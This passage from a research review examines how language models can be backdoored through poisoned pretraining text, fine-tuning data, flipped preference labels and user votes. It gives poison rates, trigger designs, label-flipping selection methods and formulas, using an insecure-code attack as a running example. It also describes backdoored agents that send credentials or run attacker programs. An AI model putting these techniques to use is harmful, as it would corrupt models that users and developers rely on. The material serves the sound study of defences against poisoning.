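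Something similar could happen with insecure code. If every poisoned example mentions one software library, honest coding answers about other libraries might help the model link the flaw to that library and repeat it in situations the attacker never covered. This is too uncertain to rely on yet, because the experiments used small models, almost entirely with adapters, and did not include pretraining. Still, the experiments undermine the idea that an open project is safe because honest contributions will outnumber malicious ones. They also show that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could find nothing wrong.

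### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not put their main models through post-training, the later stages of training that a backdoor must survive to affect users. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites their work as evidence that such backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training.

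In 2024 Zhang and colleagues ran the first test that started with pretraining. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data, and tested four planted behaviours. Three persisted: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating confidential instructions after a trigger, and favouring certain products or false claims without a trigger. The fourth, obeying harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably persist.

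The gibberish backdoor was the most robust. After both stages of clean training, some models still produced gibberish in up to 100% of their answers to prompts containing the trigger, and the effect persisted when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens. That share is a million tokens, more than twice as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiment could not show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the training data mattered. The researchers also counted an effect as persisting if the model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, so even a small effect could count.

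The result for harmful requests was reassuring, but it conflicted with an earlier, better-known experiment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two backdoors, one of which made it insert vulnerabilities into code. According to Souly and colleagues, both survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Of the early results, this is the closest to the attack in the running example. But Zhang and colleagues object that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker could get such access. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a firmly established backdoor, but left open whether an outsider could establish one.

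Souly and colleagues further trained two of their poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo models on examples in which German questions received English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia. However, the researchers designed these examples to counter behaviour they had planted themselves. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can counter it only by luck or because ordinary safety training happens to cover it.

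*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a behaviour that ordinary safety training does cover. The researchers poisoned supervised fine-tuning data so that four models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, would obey harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. Poisoning about 90 of the examples that taught the models to refuse harmful requests, or 2% of them, made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, with either DPO or RLHF, then reduced the success rate to nearly zero in every model.

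Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it, because poisoning both stages worked better than poisoning either one alone. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples had no effect after clean DPO, and poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data together gave a success rate of 100%. With RLHF, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect alone, but it preserved an earlier backdoor in the larger models.

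These results show that poison planted earlier can make later poison more effective. They are weaker evidence that a backdoor remains after clean training has suppressed it, because the preference training in these combined attacks was never clean. When the researchers put a clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages, the later poison could not revive the earlier backdoor. That is good news for developers who are confident in their preference data, but those who draw on open inputs at both stages have to consider the two together.

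Other kinds of clean training have been less effective at removing backdoors. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks by running commands. A trigger in a code comment made the agents send a file of credentials to an attacker. Clean supervised fine-tuning on software tasks reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for fixing bugs, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. The experiment provides useful evidence about how backdoors respond to later training, but little about how hard they are to plant through data, because the attacker supplied the whole model.

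One explanation for the mixed results is that later training removes a behaviour best when it rewards the opposite. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and in both Zhang's and Sanderson's experiments it removed backdoors that made models obey them. Rewarding an agent for fixing bugs does not directly penalise its response to a trigger that never appears during training. This explanation is incomplete, because fine-tuning on ordinary software tasks greatly weakened Zhan and colleagues' backdoor. But if it is roughly right, a backdoor that recommends insecure code would be harder to remove than one that produces openly harmful answers. Clean preference data would counter the insecure-code backdoor only if people had compared secure and insecure answers, and probably only if some of those answers concerned the library the attacker had chosen.

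### Survival by model size and stage

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) is the most complete test of a pretraining backdoor so far. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. All training after pretraining was clean and followed the same order as Olmo 3's. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

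In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which might appear naturally in an employee's request. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. The table gives the share of triggered requests on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the share of individual attempts on which the finished agent issued the command.

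| Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Finished agent, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Clean supervised fine-tuning made this backdoor much more visible. The researchers attribute this to the conversation format, because a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned to respond to requests as an agent and so has little opportunity to show the backdoor. A developer who tested the model straight after pretraining could therefore have badly underestimated the danger. The DPO and reinforcement learning that followed fine-tuning made little difference.

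Larger models were more vulnerable at every stage after pretraining, which agrees with Bowen and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are easier to poison. However, the three sizes tested cover a narrow range compared with commercial models. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with the final figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Success depended heavily on the trigger and on how the attackers wrote the poison. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest agent's final rate was 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% for single attempts. The figures in the table come from documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as technical notes. When the poison was sample conversations showing the behaviour, the largest agent's final rate for the file-path trigger was only 3.2%. The researchers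 suggest that the prose taught the model a supposed fact it could apply in many situations, while the conversations taught a pattern of response that clean training overwrote more easily. Prose is also harder to filter out, because it looks like any other technical document.

The 92.7% in the table came from a poison rate of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents in this experiment, so it should not be combined with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. When the researchers reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare-string trigger, and a higher poison rate of 0.01% produced a lower figure, 0.8%, so the results at this level are mostly noise. The researchers did not test the more effective file-path trigger with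 so few documents. The 2,500 documents were also short, with about 500,000 tokens in total, not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents.

An attack with a low success rate could still do serious damage, because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to run the command only once. In the running example, a chatbot with a rate of 1% or 2% would still give sound code to most programmers who asked about the library. The experiment planted one fixed command. The researchers leave open whether an attacker could teach an agent to insert subtle flaws suited to each project, and whether that behavior would also last.

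### Whether poison that enters late lasts longer

Behaviours planted through poisoned web pages have to persist through all the training that follows pretraining, while user feedback is added near the end of training or even after a model's release. If clean training gradually removes planted behaviours, those planted through user feedback should be more likely to last.

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of timing within a single stage. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all the poison at the beginning, later training on clean examples mostly removed the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after 100,000 of them. Poison at the end was very effective if there were at least 100 poisoned examples. This supports the argument about feedback, but only for a constant learning rate. When the rate fell steadily during training, as it does in many real training runs, poison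 at the end mostly failed because the last updates were too small. Spreading the poison evenly worked best with both kinds of learning rate.

After the researchers planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, they continued pretraining on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The model also stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident. An attacker who poisons the data late in training may therefore get a stronger backdoor, but one that similar phrases can also set off.

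Sanderson and colleagues come closest to testing timing across stages. They put an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF in turn. A backdoor planted during fine-tuning largely disappeared by the end, while one planted during DPO persisted. This fits the argument's prediction, but the comparison doesn't isolate timing. The two backdoors came from different kinds of data and different training methods, and in both cases the researchers also poisoned the reward model used in the last stage. They also flipped the preference labels themselves rather than using votes from users. A direct test would plant the same behaviour through web text and through ratings, with clean training after each, and measure both effects in the finished model.

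Even if poison added late in training lasts better within one model, it may not last better from one model to the next. A poisoned page can remain in a web archive and enter every new model trained from scratch on that archive. A poisoned rating carries over only if the provider reuses old ratings or builds the next model from the current one. If the provider keeps collecting ratings, later ones from honest users also serve as clean training.

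A longer-lasting effect also doesn't necessarily require fewer poisoned examples. The evidence that the number needed stays nearly constant comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where the model directly imitates the poisoned text. In RLHF, a false label first has to distort the reward model, and Clarke and colleagues cite an attack by Rando and Tramèr that failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

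## How false preference labels change a model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr needed more than 2,000 false labels, or 5% of their preference data, to plant a backdoor in a chatbot. About 200 were enough to corrupt the reward model used to train it. The numbers differ because RLHF trains the reward model on the labels and then trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores, and the effect of a false label can weaken at either step.

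### From labels to scores

For each prompt x, the chatbot writes two answers and a person picks the better one. The developer trains the reward model on these choices to give any answer y a score, r(x, y).

The usual basis for this training is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

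Only the gap between the two scores matters. If the gap is zero, people are equally likely to choose either answer, and if it is 2, about 88% of them choose A. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −Σ ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose that 1,000 of the comparisons each pair secure code with insecure code, and that honest raters always choose the secure code. An attacker flips a share f of these labels. If the reward model learns one gap, Δ, for all 1,000 comparisons, its average loss is

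−(1 − f) ln σ(Δ) − f ln σ(−Δ)

This is smallest when σ(Δ) = 1 − f, so the predicted probability of choosing secure code equals the share of labels that favour it. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln((1 − f)/f)

The gap is 2.94 with 50 false labels (5%), 0.85 with 300 (30%), and zero with 500 (50%). An attacker who controls a minority of the labels can shrink the gap but can't reverse it, so the reward model still scores secure code higher.

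Honest raters also disagree with each other. If only 75% of them chose the secure code, the gap would be 1.10 without an attack and 0.97 if an attacker flipped a random 5% of the labels. A training method that tolerates that much honest disagreement can also tolerate a fair number of malicious labels.

The attacker's task is much easier when honest raters are almost evenly split. If 52% of labels favour the secure code, flipping 5% of all the labels from secure to insecure leaves 47% in its favour, so most labels now favour the insecure code. Honest raters could well be split that closely when comparing secure and insecure code, because a rater who only checks whether a program runs may not notice the vulnerability.

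### Why a trigger defeats the honest majority

Honest labels protect the reward model only when they concern the same kind of comparison as the false ones. Rando and Tramèr's dataset held about 42,500 comparisons, so an attacker who controls 0.5% of it controls 212. If the attacker adds a rare trigger word to those 212 prompts and flips their labels, no honest comparison contains the word, and all of the evidence about prompts with the trigger comes from the attacker. Among those prompts f is close to 1, and the formula gives a large negative gap. More honest data will not correct the gap unless some of that data contains the trigger.

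A trigger that occurs naturally, such as the name of a software library, is harder to exploit. If 50 honest comparisons also mention the library, the attacker's 212 labels make up 81% of the total and the gap is −1.44. If 500 honest comparisons mention it, the false labels make up only 30% and the honest ones outweigh them. An obscure library would therefore be easier to exploit, but fewer programmers would ask about it.

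A real reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, rather than fitting each group of prompts separately as this calculation assumes. What it learns from clean comparisons therefore also affects its scores for answers to triggered prompts, which is one reason an attacker needs more than a handful of examples even when no honest label contradicts them.

### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage of RLHF, the developer trains the chatbot, π, to maximise

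average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the chatbot before this stage, and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new chatbot's answers have drifted from the old one's. The number β sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving answer A rather than answer B by exp(Δ/β).

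The table applies this to the 1,000 code comparisons. Its last two columns show how training changes the odds of secure over insecure code.

| False labels | Learned gap Δ | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 19 times higher | 6 trillion times higher |
| 30% | 0.85 | 2.3 times higher | 4,800 times higher |
| 50% | 0 | None | None |
| 70% | −0.85 | 2.3 times lower | 4,800 times lower |
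| 95% | −2.94 | 19 times lower | 6 trillion times lower |

When β is 1, the model's odds of giving one response rather than another are multiplied by the ratio of labels favouring the first to labels favouring the second. A smaller β exaggerates the majority preference, so it suppresses an attack when the false labels are in the minority and strengthens it when they are in the majority. An attacker who uses a trigger needs a majority only among the labels for prompts that contain it, not across the whole dataset.

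The figures apply to a chatbot that has fully optimised its reward, and real training stops long before the odds reach trillions to one. The formula also multiplies the original chatbot's odds, so an answer that π_ref almost never gives starts with very low odds. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has the chatbot write answers, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the chatbot never writes the attacker's preferred answer during training, PPO cannot reinforce it.

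DPO instead expresses the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities, which turns the Bradley–Terry loss into

loss = −Σ ln σ(β · [ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

RLHF and DPO have the same best solution in theory, but DPO trains directly on the answers in the dataset, whether or not the chatbot would have written them.

### Where false labels lose their force

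Rando and Tramèr simulated a hired annotator who writes prompts and labels the answers. They used comparisons from a published Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They added a trigger word to some of the prompts and flipped the corresponding labels, then trained reward models and chatbots based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

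Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which a reward model gave the harmless answer the higher score. With 0.5% poison, the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts was 42.5%, compared with 73.3% for a clean one. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. A reward model that reversed all its usual judgments would have been about 27% accurate on triggered prompts, so the reversal was partial at 0.5% poison and almost complete at 5%, where accuracy was 28.2%.

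The finished chatbots of both sizes showed the backdoor only once 5% of the comparisons were false. More poisoned data made the reward model more confident in its wrong judgments and gave PPO more triggered prompts to train on. Rando and Tramèr also note that an attacker cannot choose or label the answers the chatbot generates during PPO. They suggest that RLHF's tolerance of ordinary disagreement among annotators also makes it harder to poison.

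The 5% figure depends on the experiment's set-up. At a 3% poisoning rate, the attack worked if PPO went through the data twice, or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, although that narrower backdoor spread little to other topics. The experiment also assumed that the developer would reuse the reward model's prompts for PPO. With fresh prompts, the trigger would probably not have appeared during PPO, and the attack might have failed at any of these rates.

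*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger attacker, who adds new comparisons with answers written for the attack. The goal was to make a chatbot mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably, without any trigger. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to a dataset of 349,000 derived from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6%) to one of 44,000 from Anthropic. They also put some of the planted answers into the supervised fine-tuning data.

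The researchers trained the chatbot with best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. The chatbot wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning the share of answers with the wanted mention had grown over the rounds and reached at least 10%. In ten of the twelve attempts at favourable publicity, that share reached 95% or more. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases the share stayed at or below 3%.

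Every attack succeeded when the chatbot already produced the wanted mention more than 5.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean chatbot already mentioned that often. By the same logic, an attacker who wanted insecure code and could supply only labels would do best to promote a mistake that the chatbot already makes fairly often.

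The researchers acknowledge that people would soon notice a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in almost every answer. Their experiment is better evidence that repeated training can amplify a planted preference than that an attacker could hide one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, found that the second stage gave much less protection. They flipped labels to promote a particular answer, again without a trigger. In a dataset of 30,000 comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, made the reward model rank that answer above the others almost every time. They then ran RLHF with a randomly chosen target answer, which the clean chatbot gave less than 1% of the time. The attack succeeded 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5%.

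The dataset's many near-identical answers help explain why so few labels were enough. The attackers could find the comparisons that involved answers like their target and flip those. As with a trigger, they controlled most of the relevant labels while changing only a tiny fraction of the total. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once, and promoting a single answer is a much narrower goal than changing how a chatbot writes code. Still, their result makes it hard to treat 5% as a safety margin for RLHF in general.

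### Preferences that raters barely express

The formula suggests that an attacker can shift a preference more easily if honest raters don't care much about it. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea by trying to make a chatbot's answers longer. Longer answers cost more to produce, and customers often pay by the token. The labels in their dataset recorded which answer was less harmful, so length was a minor consideration.

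Their method, RankPoison, considers comparisons in which the rejected answer was longer. It leaves out those whose flipping would most damage the reward model's ability to tell safe answers from harmful ones, then flips those with the largest difference in length. With 5% of the labels flipped, the average answer after PPO grew from 63 to 86 tokens, while the share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%. Flipping random comparisons in which the rejected answer was longer raised the average to only 74 tokens and the share of harmful answers to 13.7%.

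Removing the reward model's mild preference for short answers was enough to make the chatbot's answers about a third longer. The reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs before the attack and in 50.2% afterwards. In another test, the attack made the chatbot use exclamation marks in 76% of its answers, up from less than 2%.

The researchers also tried to limit the effect to questions that began with a common word, a trigger that is easy to hide in a dataset. The poisoned chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of the others, so the planted behaviour was not confined to questions with the trigger.

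Making a chatbot generally more harmful takes far more false labels when the labels themselves are about harm. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, using DPO and Anthropic's harmlessness data. Without a trigger, they had to flip 25% of the labels even when they chose the most influential ones. This had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, and 50% is also where the Bradley–Terry gap disappears.

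Insecure code probably falls between these cases. Honest raters would reject a crude flaw that any programmer could spot, so their labels would far outnumber the attacker's. If the flaw is subtle enough for raters to miss, they may choose between the two answers on clarity or brevity, and a few percent of false labels could then decide which answer most labels favor.

### What changes with DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the amount of poison DPO needs to take on a backdoor depends on how the poisoned examples are chosen. When they chose the examples at random, DPO needed 4% to 5%, much the same as Rando and Tramèr needed with PPO. Their most widely quoted result, that DPO needs only 0.5%, about a tenth as much as PPO, applies when the examples are chosen with the help of a model trained on the clean data.

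To select which labels to flip, the attackers found the comparisons in which the clean model most strongly favoured the honest answer. They added the trigger to those prompts and flipped their labels. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 3.42 with 0.5% of the data poisoned by selection and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random. Attackers who knew the data and the model therefore needed only about an eighth as many flipped labels to get nearly the same score.

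An outsider may not have that knowledge. The most influential examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs, so an attacker might sometimes be able to use one model as a stand-in for another. Rando and Tramèr also selected examples with a clean reward model, but this helped little with PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages reduce the benefit of careful selection.

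Sanderson and colleagues similarly found that poisoned preference data alone planted a backdoor through DPO in their smallest model but had almost no effect through RLHF. This is good evidence that DPO can be more vulnerable to backdoors than RLHF, although the size of the difference depends on the attack.

The choice of base model can matter even more. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, used DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They poisoned 3% of the comparisons so that the models would mention a chosen company, politician or political topic when a prompt contained a trigger. Averaged over four targets, the attack raised the share of answers mentioning the target by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others, so the finding that larger models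 are easier to poison in pretraining doesn't clearly apply to preference data.

The success rate also depended on the trigger. Across eight triggers, it ranged from 5% to 97% for the same company in the same Llama 3 model, and phrases that looked out of place in the prompt tended to work best. A success rate measured with only one trigger is therefore weak evidence of a model's general resistance.

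Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly linearly with the share of poison. They concluded that even minimal poison can substantially change a model, but their figures suggest a more cautious reading. With one company as the target and Llama 3 as the model, each extra percentage point of poison made mentions about four times as frequent, from a baseline of about 0.06% of answers. At that rate, 1% poison would produce a mention in roughly one answer in 400, and 5% would produce one in most answers.

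They then tested other training methods that, like DPO, don't use a reward model. When the trigger was meant to make answers less helpful or more harmful, the average damage score was 30 for DPO and 23 for IPO, a variant that reduces overfitting. rDPO, a variant designed to cope with noisy labels, scored 29, so it gave almost no protection. That makes sense if rDPO assumes that labeling mistakes are random, because an attacker concentrates them in examples that contain the trigger.

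In one experiment, two models learned a rule broader than the poisoned examples. Fu and colleagues marked clean prompts with the years 2022 and 2023, and poisoned ones with 2024 and 2025. Both models also became much less helpful on prompts marked 2026 or 2027, years they had never seen in training. An attacker could use a similar method to plant behaviour that begins only after a model's release.

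### Choosing the fewest labels

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied how few labels an attacker would need to flip in principle. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and computes a score from them. If the features are fixed, the labels affect the learned scores only through one total for each feature. When a dataset has many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flipped labels therefore produce exactly the same reward model, and the attacker can look for the smallest set.

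This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently. The researchers applied the method to the 5% of labels that RankPoison had selected and trained three models with DPO. The method removed a larger share of the flips in larger datasets, with 8% to 13% removed in a dataset of 74,000 comparisons and 20% to 30% in one of 161,000. It removed none in a dataset of 3,820, because the models had more features than there were training examples.

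Flipping fewer labels sometimes weakened the attack. In the larger dataset, the original flips made one model's answers 55% longer, while the reduced set made them 27% longer. In the smaller dataset, the effect stayed about the same or grew. The method also assumes that the attacker can see the whole dataset and change any label, which few people outside an organisation could do unless the data is public. Whether an attacker has that access matters much more than needing up to 30% fewer flips.

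Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, treat DPO itself as a puzzle about adding up vectors. They study a simplified chatbot whose log-probabilities depend linearly on its parameters. At each training step, the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Flipping one label changes the gradient by

β · o · (ψ(A) − ψ(B))

where ψ lists an answer's features and o is 1 if the person preferred A and −1 if they preferred B. The change is the same whatever the chatbot has learned so far. An attacker with a particular target model in mind can therefore work out the total change needed and search for the fewest flips that add up to it.

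The same calculation can show that an attack is impossible. If g is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target model, an exact attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no set of K flips could come close enough to the target. They add that a dataset that fails these conditions isn't necessarily vulnerable.

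Pathmanathan and colleagues trained real models and found that a smaller β made them more vulnerable to false labels. The lower bound seems to imply the opposite, because each flipped label moves the gradient less when β is small. The two results are compatible because g itself depends on β, and a smaller β also lets the chatbot move further from its original behaviour.

Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on up to 401 real comparisons, and built each test so that a solution with seven or ten label flips existed. The methods recovered these hidden solutions well under favourable conditions. This shows that an attacker could find an efficient set of flips if one exists, but not how often one exists for a harmful goal, or whether the methods would work on a full language model.

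### Does more RLHF mean more exposure?

A developer can do more RLHF by training harder on the same labels or by collecting more labels. Training harder usually helps an attack that has already corrupted the scores, as the results from best-of-N and longer PPO runs show. Wang and colleagues also found that extra PPO training made chatbots more vulnerable to RankPoison, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that extra passes of DPO had a similar effect. These results agree with the exp(Δ/β) formula, but the formula also implies that harder training suppresses an attack when honest labels still determine which answer scores higher.

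Collecting more labels increases exposure only if it lets in more attackers or gives each of them more influence. If the new labels are mostly honest, they make an attack without a trigger harder. Yang and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nika and colleagues, which found that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. In pretraining, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as the dataset grew. More honest labels may not make an attack with a rare trigger harder, because labels that don't contain the trigger do little to counteract it. None of these preference experiments tested this by planting the same triggered backdoor in datasets of very different sizes.

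The best argument that RLHF increases exposure to poisoning is that one label can affect many answers. A reward model applies what it has learned to answers that no person has rated, and the chatbot trains on its scores. Rando and Tramèr found that supervised fine-tuning did not produce a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts, even when 10% of the data was poisoned, whereas RLHF did. They concluded that RLHF made the backdoor generalise.

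Later experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, who planted a similar backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, weaken that conclusion. The results probably differ because their training examples directly showed the chatbot obeying harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr's attacker could only choose between existing answers, and the more harmful of two answers may still not be very harmful. An attacker who can write answers therefore seems to have a considerable advantage over one who can only label them, whether or not the model then goes through RLHF.

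The argument that RLHF is not more exposed to poisoning relies on its two-stage process and its tolerance of noisy labels, but both protections have limits. DPO removes the separate stages. Even with a reward model, the second stage offers little protection if the chatbot already gives the attacker's preferred answer fairly often. Tolerance of noise works best against scattered mistakes, but the more effective attacks concentrate false labels on a trigger, a narrow target or a question that honest raters barely consider.

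So more RLHF doesn't automatically make a model easier to poison, and the 5% threshold is not a general property of RLHF. The experiments also cover a narrow range of conditions. Most used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and even the 2025 work by Kusaka and colleagues relied partly on Llama 2, a model from 2023. The experiments used datasets collected in advance, whereas a company may keep collecting comparisons as its chatbot changes. If the chatbot started recommending insecure code to everyone, honest raters could see those answers and vote against them, but they would rarely see the answers a backdoor produces, because few of their prompts would contain the trigger.

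## What an ordinary user can do with prompts and votes

The weakest attacker considered here has an ordinary account and can type prompts and rate replies, but cannot write a reply or edit a dataset. Votes alone seem a poor way to teach a chatbot anything new, because a user can only approve of what the chatbot has already written. Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean chatbot already mentioned in about 5% of its answers, and a newly invented animal would appear in none of them.

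But users also write the prompts, and Hillel and colleagues showed that this can be enough to get around the limit. In one of their experiments, which is close to the attack in the running example, simulated votes made a model write insecure code.

### How a model can learn something new from its own answers

Users can't write a chatbot's answers directly, but the chatbot will usually repeat a harmless-looking statement if they ask it to. The provider then records the statement as the chatbot's own answer, and a thumbs-up marks it as a good one.

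A prompt that simply dictated the answer would teach the model very little, however, because of how the training works. Hillel and colleagues mostly used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of from pairs. It minimises

loss = average of 1 − σ(f · β · [ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z(x)])

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z(x) is the KL divergence between the new chatbot's answers and the old one's. When training starts, the two chatbots are identical, so the expression in square brackets is zero and every vote has the same weight. A vote's effect on the model then depends on how much the answer's probability can change.

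Suppose the model answers a prompt with the attacker's statement with probability p, and honestly otherwise. A thumbs-up raises the log-odds of the statement in proportion to 1 − p, but the attacker can cast that vote only when the statement appears, which has probability p. The average gain per request is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The gain falls to about a twenty-fifth of that maximum when p is 1% or 99%, and to zero when the model always gives the statement. The attacker can double the gain by also voting against the honest answer whenever it appears.

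An effective prompt therefore gives the model a good chance of producing either answer. With the researchers' prompts, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false answer 47% of the time and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 gave it 43%. Zephyr-7B, an older open-weight model, included it in 68% of its replies, sometimes with extra text around it. The researchers did not train GPT-5 and used it only to check that a strong model would respond to such prompts the same way.

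What the model learns from the poisoned prompt must also change its answers to other people's ordinary questions. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, and it is more likely if the poisoned prompt includes the question the attacker expects those people to ask.

### What the votes changed

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B. Hillel and colleagues simulated the records a malicious user would leave and mixed them with ordinary feedback from a public dataset, usually 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000. They then gave the model multiple-choice tests, in which it chose between a sound answer and a false or insecure one, and open-ended tests, in which GPT-4o judged the answers it wrote.

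| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Test | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51% to 65% |
| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 81% |
| Fake financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Multiple choice | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
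| Invented animals and fake news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open-ended | No lasting effect |
| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |
| Belief in an invented animal, using DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 11% |
| Belief in an invented animal, using DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the statement that treated the invented animal as real 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the poisoned prompts had included the question about the animal. Choosing between the two options at random would give 50%, so 51% is what we would expect if the votes had removed the model's tendency to choose the true statement without training it to treat the animal as real. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, instead of prompting the model to produce them, the figure was 97%.

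The multiple-choice test may also have made the attack look more effective than it was. Like the poisoned prompts, it showed the model both statements and asked for one of them, so the model could have learned to favour the false statement only when it was shown. The open-ended results suggest that this is much of what happened. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, the model still gave its original answers to ordinary questions about the invented animals or the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples, half of the training data, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect that more poison would close the gap, but an ordinary user could not supply even half of the feedback.

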